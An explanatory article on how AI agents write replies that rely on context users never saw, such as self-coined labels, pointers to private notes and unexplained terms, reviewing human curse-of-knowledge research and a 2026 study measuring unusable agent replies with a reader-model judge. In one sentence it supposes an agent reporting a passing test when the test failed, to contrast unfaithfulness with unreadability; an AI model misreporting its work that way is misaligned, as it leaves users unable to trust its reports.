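# When AI assistants assume that users have seen what they have seen

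## What an assistant sees that its user does not

AI assistants often write as if the user had seen everything the assistant has seen. A message may refer to a file that only the assistant opened, an idea that the assistant numbered in its own notes, or a technical term the user doesn't know. Every sentence in such a message can be true, and the user may still be unable to understand it. This happens in ordinary chat, but the problem is worse when the assistant works as an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands or search. A user hands over a task, goes away for an hour, and comes back to the agent's reply, which is often the only part of the session they read.

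Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, divide a session into the user's view and the private context. The user's view holds the user's own messages, the files the user supplied and the agent's earlier replies. The private context is everything else that the agent read or wrote during the work. A reply has an information gap when it contains an expression that nobody could interpret from the reply and the user's view. Some gaps are pointers to unseen material, such as "see section 4 of the notes" when the user has no notes. Others are coined labels, which are names, numbers or short forms that the agent made up while working. Jiang and colleagues judged 54 percent of 480 agent replies unusable, most of them because of such gaps.

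### The curse of knowledge in people

People make a similar mistake, and the research on them is much older. The mistake is usually called the curse of knowledge, a name that comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber credited the phrase to Robin Hogarth. Economists had generally assumed that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed person would conclude, and the three researchers stated this assumption and tested it.

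Let I₀ be what the less informed person knows, and let I₁ be what the better informed person knows, which includes all of I₀ and something more. Write E(X | I₀) for the best forecast of a quantity X from I₀. If the better informed person has to forecast the other's forecast, the extra information should drop out, and the answer should be exactly E(X | I₀). Probability theory calls this the law of iterated expectations. The curse of knowledge is a departure from it, which the paper models as a weighted average:

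E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

At w = 0 there is no curse, and at w = 1 the better informed person treats everyone else as equally well informed. Suppose uninformed people would predict that a company earned $2 a share, and it earned $3. Someone who knows the real figure and has w = 0.5 will guess that they predicted $2.50.

To measure w, Camerer and colleagues first gave 51 students at the Wharton School reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later they ran two small markets with nine student traders in each. The traders read the same reports plus the actual 1980 earnings, then bought and sold an asset whose dividend equaled the first group's average prediction. The actual earnings didn't help in pricing the asset, and a trader who relied on them could lose money. Prices still settled between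 the uninformed prediction and the true figure, so the data ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1.

Thirty-two business students in Chicago were paid to do the same guessing task outside a market, but payment did not remove the bias. Thirteen of them heard the right answer after every guess, and they were no less biased than the other 19. Trading in a market did cut the bias by about half, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active. Another group of Chicago students, who had not seen the 1980 earnings, guessed the first group's predictions and showed no bias. The bias therefore came from the extra information, not from a general inability to guess what other people think.

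The paper also suggests how the extra information might mislead the people who have it. The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A trader who knew this might assume that any reader would have noticed the remark and added the 30 cents back, when the remark stands out only to someone who already knows how earnings turned out.

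The most famous demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation. Newton had "tappers" choose from a list of 25 well-known songs and knock out the rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners recognized 2.5 percent of the 120 songs tapped, or three songs. According to another retelling, also titled *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers had predicted 50 percent. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they knock, which listeners can't. The experiment illustrates the problem well but is a poor guide to its size, because the task removes nearly everything a listener would need to identify the song.

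More tightly controlled experiments find much smaller effects. In a 2007 study, Birch and Bloom showed adults a story about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Vicki saw none of this, so knowing where the violin went should not have changed their estimates. Participants who knew it was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been, gave red an average of 34 percent, compared with 23 percent for those who knew only that it was in "another container". The difference is about 0.47 standard deviations.

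In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment seven times, mostly with far larger groups than the original 50 or so per condition. Their combined estimate of the effect was 0.20, less than half the original. They also doubted that the task measures the bias cleanly. In two of the experiments, participants gave red a higher rating even when they knew that the violin was in the purple container, which self-centered reasoning does not explain. In *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, however, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) found the bias reliably across three experiments with 283, 281 and 744 participants.

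The bias is real, and its size depends heavily on the task. Knowing one hidden fact in a cartoon story shifts people's judgments a little, while hearing a melody in their head as they tap it shifts them enormously, if retellings of the tapping study have the numbers right. These figures can't be applied to language models, which may go wrong for other reasons. But models can be tested in the same way, by comparing what a writer assumes the reader knows with what the reader has had a chance to learn.

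Expert writing is probably the closest human parallel to an agent's report. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge* describes a lecture in which the psychologist Steven Pinker blamed the bias for most opaque prose, because writers leave jargon unexplained and skip steps that seem too obvious to mention. His example was a sentence about the "rabbit illusion", in which taps on the wrist, elbow and shoulder feel like one series hopping up the arm. The sentence came from a journal meant for a wide readership, but Pinker had no idea what it meant, even after almost 40 years of teaching and research on perception. He doubted that trying harder to imagine the reader is enough, and advised writers to show drafts to a representative reader.

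### Common ground and audience design

The trader and the tapper misjudge common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation know and know that they share. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates why knowing that it is shared matters with Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to work, each must expect to be there and must also believe that both of them expect it.

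The same entry separates communal from personal common ground. Two pediatricians who have just met can use the vocabulary of pediatrics because each can assume that the other learned it. Two old friends can refer to "that awful hotel" because both of them stayed there. An agent can wrongly assume either kind of common ground. It assumes communal common ground when it uses an established statistical abbreviation without explaining it, and personal common ground when it writes "the second run" about runs the user never saw.

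*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term grounding for the way people build common ground as they talk. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan confirms. Alan's first utterance was not enough to ask the question, because Barbara had not yet shown that she understood it. People aim to meet the grounding criterion, which requires both sides to believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Silence doesn't normally meet that standard, so speakers look for nods, "uh huh", a next remark that makes sense, and continued attention. A speaker who is unsure of a name may say it with a rising tone and wait to see whether the listener recognizes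 it.

How much of this is possible depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties a medium can have, such as letting people see each other or receive a message as its author produces it. Face-to-face talk has six of them. Letters and email have two, which let the recipient reread the message and the writer revise it before sending.

An agent's reply is much more like a letter than a conversation. Nobody nods or looks puzzled while the agent works, so it gets no feedback to correct its choice of words. Clark and Brennan also observe that people try to do more in one turn when changing speakers takes more effort, and long end-of-task reports fit that pattern. But a letter writer can redraft freely because no listener is waiting. Newspaper reporters get no immediate feedback either, and they cope by imagining a class of readers and working out what those readers can be expected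 to know. Lack of feedback makes it easier for an agent to wrongly assume that its user has seen what it has, but the agent can still avoid this mistake.

Linguists use the term "audience design" for fitting an utterance to a particular listener. In *When Do Speakers Take Into Account Common Ground?*, Horton and Keysar (1996) asked whether speakers do this from the start or add it at the end. *Audience design*, a University of Edinburgh linguistics course page, outlines the setup, in which a speaker has to describe a triangle to a listener. The speaker can also see a smaller triangle, which in some trials the listener cannot. "The big triangle" makes sense only if both people can see both triangles. With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when the listener could see both. Under time pressure, their wording no longer depended on what the listener could see.

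Horton and Keysar took this to mean that speakers first plan an utterance without regard to common ground, then screen the plan for violations. Speakers in a hurry cut the screening short. Other researchers put more weight on memory. They argue that whatever a speaker strongly associates with a partner comes to mind as shared, without a separate record of who saw what. Both accounts agree that explicitly tracking this takes effort, and motivation is not a reliable substitute for tracking it. In a 2012 study by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, speakers were more likely to say "big", which hinted at the hidden object, when they could earn points or cash by keeping that object secret.

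People who work together develop shorthand all the time, and it isn't a problem in itself. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes two partners who had to keep identifying the same object for each other. They needed 11 words by the third round and four by the sixth. The short description worked because both partners were present as it got shorter. People tend to return to longer descriptions when they talk to a newcomer. An AI agent develops its shorthand alone, then uses it with a user who never saw the longer descriptions it replaced.

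### Where private context builds up

An agent works largely by making tool calls, which are requests to a program, and reading the tool outputs that the program returns. A long session contains dozens of these calls and outputs, and they are only one of the channels through which an assistant accumulates context that its user may not see. Products differ in how much of each channel they display, so the descriptions below cover typical cases.

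- Tool outputs bring in file contents, search results, error messages and logs. The user may get a one-line entry for each command, perhaps with the full output folded behind a click. In many products the user gets nothing.
- Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before it answers. The agent compares explanations there and often gives them short names. The user sees this text in summary or not at all. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, specifies summaries only for that model, and it names "references to thinking the user never saw" among the faults of messages written after long work. A name can easily drop out of the summary and still turn up in the reply.
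- Workspace files are the notes, plans, scripts and result tables that the agent writes for its own use. They frequently sit in a folder that the user could open. Someone who comes back for the result will usually read the reply first, and may never open the folder.
- Memory from earlier sessions consists of stored notes that the software loads when a new session begins. In the collaborations that Jiang and colleagues set up, every new session started from documents in the agent's workspace. A label that the agent coined on Monday is therefore in front of it again on Thursday, looking like settled vocabulary. The user typically sees no more than a notice that the software has loaded some memory.
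- Compaction summaries appear when a session grows too long. The software replaces the history with a summary that the agent writes, so that work can continue. Such a summary can keep a working name while losing the passage that explained it. It can also lose track of what the agent has already told the user. The user, at most, sees a notice that compaction took place.
- Text between tool calls is the running commentary that agents produce as they go: a remark that one theory looks wrong, or that a setting will need changing later. Some interfaces display it live, some fold it away, and some keep only the final message.

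The last of these, the agent's commentary, is awkward because it looks like something addressed to the user. It appears in the agent's context in much the same form as a reply, but whether anyone read it depends on an interface that the model may have no information about. Anthropic advises developers of long-running agents to provide a separate tool for anything the user must read word for word before the task ends, which implies that ordinary commentary does not always reach the user intact.

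In a plain chat, the assistant sees fewer things that the user does not, but there are usually some. Its reasoning is often hidden, and it may also have search results or stored notes about the user that never appear on the screen.

The line between the user's view and the private context is a simplification that can overstate or understate what the user has seen. It counts every file the user supplied as seen, but a developer who hands over a project with several thousand files may have read only a few, so the definition is lenient toward the agent in this case. A developer who watches the commands scroll past has seen more than the definition counts. The definition fits best when a person has been away and has only the reply to go on, which is also when it matters most.

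### An invented example: the failing login test

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent on a Monday to fix a login test that has been failing since the weekend. The agent runs the test and gets an error about an expired session. In its notes it lists three possible causes: H1, that the test account's password has changed; H2, that two clocks are out of sync; and H3, that the database is slow. It checks the password and the database and finds nothing wrong with either.

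It then opens a settings file called tz.env on the test server, which the developer has never looked at. The clocks went forward over the weekend, but the file holds the server at a fixed offset, so the server now runs an hour behind the machine that checks the login. A login session lasts 30 minutes. To the checking machine, every new session looks as if it ran out half an hour ago. The agent changes the setting, runs the test again, and the test passes. Between two tool calls it also remarks that the same server puts the time on a nightly sales report. Then it sends its reply:

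> Fixed, it was H2. tz.env still had the fixed offset, so I swapped it for the zone name. H1 and H3 are out. The nightly job shifts too, as noted above.

| Words in the reply | What the agent has | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| "it was H2" | Its own list of three causes, with H2 as the mismatch between two clocks | No list, and no way to tell whether H2 is a cause, a ticket or a version |
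| "tz.env still had the fixed offset" | The contents of the file, and the fact that it sits on the test server | A file name, with no hint of where the file is or what the offset did to the login |
| "H1 and H3 are out" | The results of two checks, on the password and on the database | The news that the agent excluded two unknown things |
| "as noted above" | Its own remark about the nightly sales report | Nothing above except the original request |

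The developer can tell that the test now passes, but very little else. The agent made up the labels H1, H2 and H3. The phrase "as noted above" refers to material the developer hasn't seen, including the one consequence they might have objected to, a change in the times on a sales report. Nothing seems missing to the agent, because what each expression refers to is clear from earlier in its context.

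A reply that stays within the developer's view could run like this:

> The login test passes again. The test server's clock did not move forward with the weekend's time change, so each new login looked an hour old and the test treated it as expired. I changed the time-zone setting in the server's tz.env file so that the clock follows time changes. The server also timestamps the nightly sales report, so those times will now be an hour later. Does anything rely on the old times?

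Being unreadable is a different fault from being unfaithful, which means describing the work incorrectly or leaving out a key result. An agent that reports a passing test when the test failed is unfaithful, but the unreadable reply here contains no false statement. Excessive length is another separate fault, and the unreadable reply is less than half as long as the clear one. The user can also be the one with unshared context, as when they write "do it like last time" to a model that has no record of last time.

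## How often agents' replies cannot be understood, and what is missing from them

The developer in the login example could not tell what "H2" meant, but one example does not show how common such replies are. Counting them requires a rule for deciding whether someone could understand a text from given information, and a way to apply that rule to hundreds of replies. Jiang and colleagues adapted both from research on a narrower question, whether a single sentence makes sense outside the document it came from.

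### When a sentence stands alone

Summarizers and question-answering systems often lift a sentence out of a page and show it by itself. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". Someone who sees only this sentence can't tell who "they" are or which competition it was. The repaired version names the Croatia national football team and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

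Their definition has two parts. Let s be a sentence and c the sentences that come before it. A rewritten sentence s′ is a valid decontextualization of s if:

1. a reader can interpret s′ without any context, and
2. s′ without context has the same truth-conditional meaning as s has in c.

The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true, which leaves out anything the sentence merely suggests. If someone has just asked whether Croatia ever won the World Cup, the sentence about the 2018 final suggests that the answer is no, but the rewritten version doesn't have to suggest this.

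Choi and colleagues had annotators apply the definition to more than 11,000 Wikipedia sentences. About 30 percent stood alone as written. Over 60 percent needed small edits, such as replacing a pronoun with a name, and annotators judged that small edits could not fix the remaining tenth or so. Annotators often disagreed about how much to add. One thought "the American Baking Competition" was clear enough, while another added that it was a reality television series. Some disagreement is unavoidable because how much to add depends on who the annotator imagines will read the sentence.

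Sentences from Wikipedia are much easier to rewrite so that they make sense on their own than technical prose is, since Wikipedia's writers assume little about their readers. *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (Newman, Soldaini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the surrounding paragraph and the titles supply everything a rewriter needs for 80 to 90 percent of Wikipedia sentences, but for only 20 percent of passages from scientific papers. Adding the abstract raised the share for scientific passages only to 50 percent. Five computer science researchers took an average of 88 seconds to repair a Wikipedia sentence and 299 seconds for a scientific passage. Four of the five encountered cases where the text explaining one unfamiliar name contained more unfamiliar names.

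To make the job manageable, Newman and colleagues split it into three steps: write down the questions a reader would have, find the answers in the paper, then rewrite the passage. Two of the five researchers first tried it without writing down questions, and both left abbreviations or references unexplained because, they said, they lost track of what needed explaining. The problem went away once they started with the questions. Language models from 2023 did the rewriting well but did poorly at asking the right questions and answering them.

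Jiang and colleagues built their test on the question and answer steps, but changed what the reader may consult. Choi and colleagues required a sentence to make sense without any context, which would be unreasonable for a message in an ongoing conversation. An agent's reply only has to make sense to someone who has seen what the user has seen, so the agent may use any name that the user introduced or that it explained in an earlier reply.

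### How the reader model works

Jiang and colleagues define a reply as usable if it has no information gaps, is in the user's language, and answers the request. For example, a reply that lists the files the agent changed doesn't answer the request if the user had asked for a result. A reply that doesn't meet all three criteria is a failure.

Having people judge every reply would be slow, so the researchers used a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, in place of the user. They told this reader model that it wrote the requests, knows the files it supplied and has a professional background in the field, but has seen none of the agent's work.

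1. The reader model gets the user's view and the reply, and lists the questions that the user would need answered in order to understand the reply. It ties each question to a short stretch of the reply, copied word for word, and classifies it as a question about a definition, a reference or background. Wanting more detail, such as how exactly the agent computed a figure, does not count.
2. A program adjusts the list. It adds a question about any identifier that appears in the reply and in the private context but nowhere in the user's view. It drops questions about file names and paths, on the grounds that the user could open the file.
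3. The reader model looks for an answer to each question, first in the text around the copied words, then in the rest of the reply, and then in the user's view. It may not rely on its own knowledge, and it has to quote the passage that contains the answer. A question without a quoted answer marks an information gap.
4. Two simpler checks cover the other criteria. During the first step the reader model also copies out the sentence that best answers the user's latest message, or reports that there is none. A program identifies the language of the reply from its characters.

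The quotation in the third step matters because a capable model could easily guess that "R07" is a paper and read on, as a hurried person might. If the model has only guessed, it has nothing to quote, so the gap still counts.

In one of the collaborations, a user wants a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long documents almost as well as a large one, and asks for a survey of the area and a few feasible directions. Claude Opus 5 makes 41 tool calls, including ten to read papers and 22 to run simulated studies. In its reply, it mentions that setting "reader_size: 70B" had no effect. It also writes that a retrieval method called HyDE helped with scientific documents and hurt with legal ones, "exactly R07's stated failure mode", and that another finding "replicates and refines R09".

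The reader model flags three expressions that the reply doesn't explain: "reader_size: 70B", R07 and R09. The first is a configuration setting from the agent's notes and is unrelated to the reader model that judges the reply. R07 and R09 are codes under which the agent's literature index returned two papers. The agent could have given the titles, which the user might have recognized. The name HyDE would mean nothing to most people, but the reader model doesn't flag it because its instructions are to treat common terms in the user's own field as known.

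### How well the reader model matches human judgment

Earlier models were weak at asking good questions, so the reader model had to be checked against people. Five annotators with research backgrounds in artificial intelligence, educational technology, intelligent transportation, human-computer interaction and financial technology judged 300 replies. Each read a collaboration from the beginning, saw only the user's view, and did not know which model had written a reply. They read at their normal pace and could scroll back, but could not look anything up.

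Five annotators judged whether each reply was readable as it stood, readable once someone added missing information, or either beyond repair or not an answer to the question. A reply failed if most annotators gave it one of the last two verdicts. Of the 191 replies that failed, 115 were missing information and 76 were beyond repair or did not answer the question. The reader model's verdicts compare with the annotators' as follows.

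| | Reader model fails the reply | Reader model passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most annotators fail it | 171 | 20 | 191 |
| Most annotators pass it | 34 | 75 | 109 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The two agree on 171 + 75 = 246 of the 300 replies, an accuracy of 82 percent. That should be compared with 64 percent, the accuracy of a judge who failed every reply without reading it, because most of these replies are failures.

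Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their overall failure rate but handed out verdicts at random, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The annotators' majority fails 191 of 300 replies and the reader model fails 205. By chance, both would fail a reply with probability (191/300) × (205/300) = 0.435, and both would pass it with probability (109/300) × (95/300) = 0.115. That makes p_e = 0.550, and

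κ = (0.820 − 0.550) / (1 − 0.550) = 0.60

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When Jiang and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. The reader model is therefore about as good a judge as one of the five annotators, and somewhat worse than their average.

The reader model is also stricter than the annotators. It passed 20 of the 191 replies that a majority of them failed (10 percent), and failed 34 of the 109 that a majority passed (31 percent). Many of those 34 were borderline, since one or two annotators also failed 23 of them. The model and the majority rarely disagreed about whether a reply answered the request, giving the same verdict in 290 of 300 cases.

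Replies in which the reader model found more gaps were more likely to fail with annotators. The majority failed 26 percent of the replies in which it found no gap, 71 percent of those with one, and 94 percent of those with two or more. The reader model is less reliable at locating the problems. About 68 percent of its gaps fell on words that at least one annotator had marked, and it found 61 percent of the passages that most annotators marked. Annotators spent a median of 85 seconds on replies that the majority failed and 50 seconds on the rest.

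### Failure rates by model and amount of work

The main experiment used four projects. Two were research projects, on finding mislabeled examples in datasets and answering questions about long documents. The other two were business projects, on pricing a subscription and introducing new users to a software product. In each project, a scripted user sent 15 messages over three sessions, giving short instructions and asking conceptual questions. The agent could search a library of references and run simulated studies or product tests. For each user message, it could send up to 30 messages containing tool calls.

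Eight models worked through all four projects, which produced 32 collaborations and 480 replies. The reader model failed 258 of them, or 54 percent.

| Model | Failure rate | 95% interval | After no tool calls | After 1–2 turns | After 3 or more turns | Median turns before a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 75–90% | 67% | 56% | 89% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 53–77% | 71% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
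| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 37–70% | 43% | 58% | 62% | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43–60% | 43% | 42% | 68% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 42–62% | 56% | 28% | 76% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 33–67% | 63% | 37% | 50% | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 38–57% | 39% | 44% | 63% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 22–42% | 20% | 24% | 54% | 1 |
| All models | 54% | 48–60% | 48% | 40% | 70% | 2 |

Only the top and bottom of this ranking mean much, because the intervals of the models in between overlap so heavily that another set of projects could easily reorder them. Language made no visible difference, since the rate was about 54 percent for both the two Chinese projects and the two English ones. The rate varied more between individual projects, from 41 percent for subscription pricing to 66 percent for mislabeled examples.

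Replies after three or more tool-calling turns fail most often, at 70 percent, which is 22 percentage points higher than the rate for replies after none. Part of this gap arises because Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which have the highest failure rates overall, also take the most turns and so contribute a large share of the replies in that group. Giving all eight models equal weight shrinks the gap to about 16 points. The pattern also holds within six of the eight models. The exceptions are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had equal rates, and Qwen3.6 Plus, which did worse without tool calls.

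However, replies without any tool call failed more often than replies after one or two turns, so the failure rate doesn't rise steadily with the number of turns. A likely reason is that an agent can answer a follow-up question straight from its context, using names it picked up in earlier sessions.

Claude Opus 5 did far more work than the other models. The software had to compact its history an average of 6.25 times per collaboration, but never had to compact GPT-5.6 Sol's. The extra work cannot fully explain Claude Opus 5's 82 percent failure rate, because it failed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of work in the table. Reply length does not explain the difference either. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns developers that the model's replies run longer than those of earlier Opus models, but its median reply in this experiment was 2,645 characters, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's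 2,552.

According to the same guide, the reports and notes that Claude Opus 5 writes to disk are often longer too. This may matter more, because notes from one session returned as project memory in the next, and longer notes would have exposed the agent to more of its own vocabulary. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

Of the 258 failed replies, 222 had at least one information gap, 73 did not answer the request, and 17 were in the wrong language. Some replies had more than one of these faults. Those with information gaps had 2.1 gaps on average, and at most ten. In 128 of the replies with gaps, the first gap came in the first third of the text, so a user reading from the top would get stuck before reaching most of the content.

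### What the user is missing

The 258 failed replies contained 475 information gaps. Jiang and colleagues had a language model sort the gaps into four kinds, and two annotators independently sorted 100 of them. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.69. In the table below, the first four rows are the kinds of gap, and the last two are the other ways a reply can fail. A reply can appear in several rows.

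| Kind of failure | Share of failed replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to unseen material | 46.1% | "R03", a reference the user cannot look up |
| Coined label | 42.2% | "crn_hierbm25_L", a name that the agent introduced during its work |
| Unexplained term | 23.6% | "CUPED adjustment", an established method for reducing noise in A/B tests |
| Missing background | 1.6% | A question whether the gap between 80.2 and 76.0 is stable, with no sample size |
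| Request not answered | 28.3% | A list of changes in place of the result the user asked for |
| Wrong language | 6.6% | A reply in English to a user who writes in Chinese |

Established jargon is only the third most common kind of gap, although it is what people most often complain about in expert writing. Pointers and coined labels each affect roughly a quarter of all 480 replies, including those that passed. A user can search for "CUPED" and find an explanation within a minute, but searching for "crn_hierbm25_L" would turn up nothing because the name exists only in the agent's files.

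The kinds of failure differ a great deal between models. Of Claude Opus 5's failed replies, 61 percent pointed to material the user had not seen and 65 percent contained a coined label. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained a coined label. Its most common problems were unexplained terms, at 44 percent, and unanswered requests, at 39 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an agent can do the work without putting its working labels in a reply. The evidence for this is decent but not conclusive, because GPT-5.6 Sol did less work per reply and may have coined fewer labels in the first place.

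To find out where the 198 coined labels came from, the researchers searched the agent's context for the earliest message that contained each one. About 24 percent first appeared in a file that the agent wrote during the session, and another 6 percent in the arguments of some other tool call, for example as the name the agent gave to a simulated study. A further 23 percent were already in the project memory when the session began.

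Together these sources account for 53 percent of the labels, and files that the agent wrote in the current session or an earlier one account for nearly half. The label "H2" in the login example also came from the agent's notes.

A string search can show that a label was in the notes before it was in the reply, but this does not prove that the notes caused the agent to use it, because the agent might have used the same label without keeping notes. The other 47 percent of labels first appeared somewhere else, and the researchers count any label with no earlier appearance as first used in the reply. A rule against copying names from notes would therefore miss a large share of the labels.

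### What could push the rate up or down

The 54 percent depends on several choices in the design, and they do not all push in the same direction.

The reader model's strictness is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose that it made mistakes on the 480 replies at the same rates as on the 300 that people judged, catching 89.5 percent of real failures and wrongly failing 31.2 percent of good replies. If p is the share that people would fail, the reader model should then report

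0.895 p + 0.312 (1 − p)

Setting this equal to the measured 0.5375 gives p ≈ 0.39, so the rate by human judgment would be about 39 percent. By the same reasoning, false alarms alone could produce GPT-5.6 Sol's 30 percent, so that figure is hard to interpret.

A second round of annotation, done for a later test in the same paper, gives no sign that the reader model is too strict overall. Five annotators judged 83 of the agents' ordinary replies. On average, 52 percent of the annotators failed a given reply, while the reader model failed 42 of the 83, or 51 percent. The model's error rates evidently vary with the sample, so the correction to 39 percent is unreliable, but it is still a reason not to treat 54 percent as exact.

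A more conservative count includes only the replies in which the reader model found at least two gaps, which were 114 of the 480, or 24 percent. In the validation set, people failed 94 percent of such replies.

The single reader model may also understand some models' writing better than others', which could raise or lower individual models' results without changing the overall rate much. The usual concern with such designs, that a model favors its own family's writing, doesn't apply here because none of the eight models was a Gemini model.

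Scripting the user probably raises the rate. A real person who read about R07 could ask what it was. The answer would then be part of what the user had seen, so later mentions of R07 would no longer be gaps. The person might also tell the agent to stop using codes. The scripted user sends the next message whatever the reply says, so an unexplained name can count against the agent repeatedly.

The tools may also have raised the rate. The literature index listed papers under codes such as R07, and the agent's pointers to unseen material included these codes. A search tool that returned authors and titles would have given the agent something better to cite. Real work also involves many such codes, including ticket numbers and the identifiers of code changes, so the set-up is not unrealistic. But the share of pointers would probably be lower in tasks with fewer codes.

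The system prompt includes an instruction to keep a running file, notes.md, of what the agent has tried and found. This encourages the agent to name things and preserves the names for later sessions, which probably increases the number of coined labels. The prompt also doesn't specify who reads the replies or how to write them, so the 54 percent is the rate when nobody has addressed the problem. A product whose developers spell out what a reply should contain would likely do better, since explicit requirements lowered the rate in the same paper's later tests.

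Other choices make the test lenient. The reader model has a professional background in the user's field, so a manager or customer without that background would get stuck more often. Besides counting every supplied file as read, the model ignores unfamiliar file names, so "tz.env" in the login example would pass. It can search the whole conversation for an answer, while a person who comes back after a weekend may well have forgotten a definition from the first session. The agents also do little work before replying, with a median of two tool-calling turns. If the failure rate keeps rising with the amount of work, agents that run for hours would do worse.

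The small sample makes the rate less certain but does not bias it. Each model's 60 replies came from only four collaborations. A label that an agent coins in the first session can make several later replies hard to understand, so the 60 are far from independent. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole collaborations to compute their intervals, but four is very few to resample from, and the true uncertainty for a single model is probably larger than the table shows.

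These objections affect the exact rate much more than the main finding. In the second round, the human annotators, who had no stake in the reader model's rules, also found about half of the agents' ordinary replies unusable. All seven model families had the problem to some extent.

Jiang and colleagues did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists among its current models. They didn't test Claude Fable 5 either, but Anthropic describes a similar fault in that model during sessions with many tool calls and a large working context. This fits the pattern in the experiment, although Anthropic doesn't report how often the fault occurs. The company's guide to Fable 5.2 has a topic on final reports, which suggests that it still considers advice on them useful, but this doesn't show whether the reports have become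 easier to understand. Jiang and colleagues list testing more models as one of the next steps, along with studying users from other backgrounds and logged sessions of real users who consent.

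## Why a model can know what someone has seen and still ignore it

The agent in the login example told a developer "it was H2", although the developer had never seen the list that H2 came from. Mistakes like this could have several causes, and more than one may be at work:

- The model has no estimate of what its reader knows, or a bad one.
- It has a good estimate but doesn't use it when it writes.
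- Names already in its context are the easiest ones to reuse.
- Training rewarded text that made sense to graders, who knew more than a user would.

The causes call for different fixes. If agents only lacked the information, developers could solve the problem by telling them what the user has seen. Jiang and colleagues tried this and it barely helped, which counts against the simplest version of the first explanation.

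### What models can work out about other people

In simple cases, models are good at working out what someone knows. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories set in everyday places such as shops, hospitals and offices. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so a model has to infer that she can't see through the can. All the stronger models answered more than 95 percent of such questions correctly. GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models tested, scored 98.5 percent.

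Researchers have also found such estimates inside models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier work that used simple statistical tools to read different characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity. Altering that activity changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs, so the model was relying on it to answer them.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how a model keeps a belief apart from the facts. The researchers had open models read statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and complete a sentence about the color. After a few examples, models with about 7 billion parameters answered blue for what Anna thinks and red for what is true. The researchers then copied small parts of the internal activity from one example into another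 to see which answers changed. They found that one part holds a color, while a separate part selects whether to answer for Anna or for the real world.

When the sentence began only with "The cup is", the models tended to give the real color. These texts are very short and built from templates, so they are very unlike an agent's report. But they show how a model could correctly record what someone believes and still write from the facts, because nothing in the prompt requires the belief.

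Models do much worse at estimating what a whole group of people finds difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT. They compared the ratings with difficulty levels based on real students' results, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the questions in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

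The average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while GPT-5 reached only 0.34, although it got 92 to 98 percent of the questions in each set right. The more advanced models tended to rate questions as too easy. The models' own mistakes would also have been a poor guide, since 70 percent of the medical questions that people found hardest were answered correctly by over 90 percent of the models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge.

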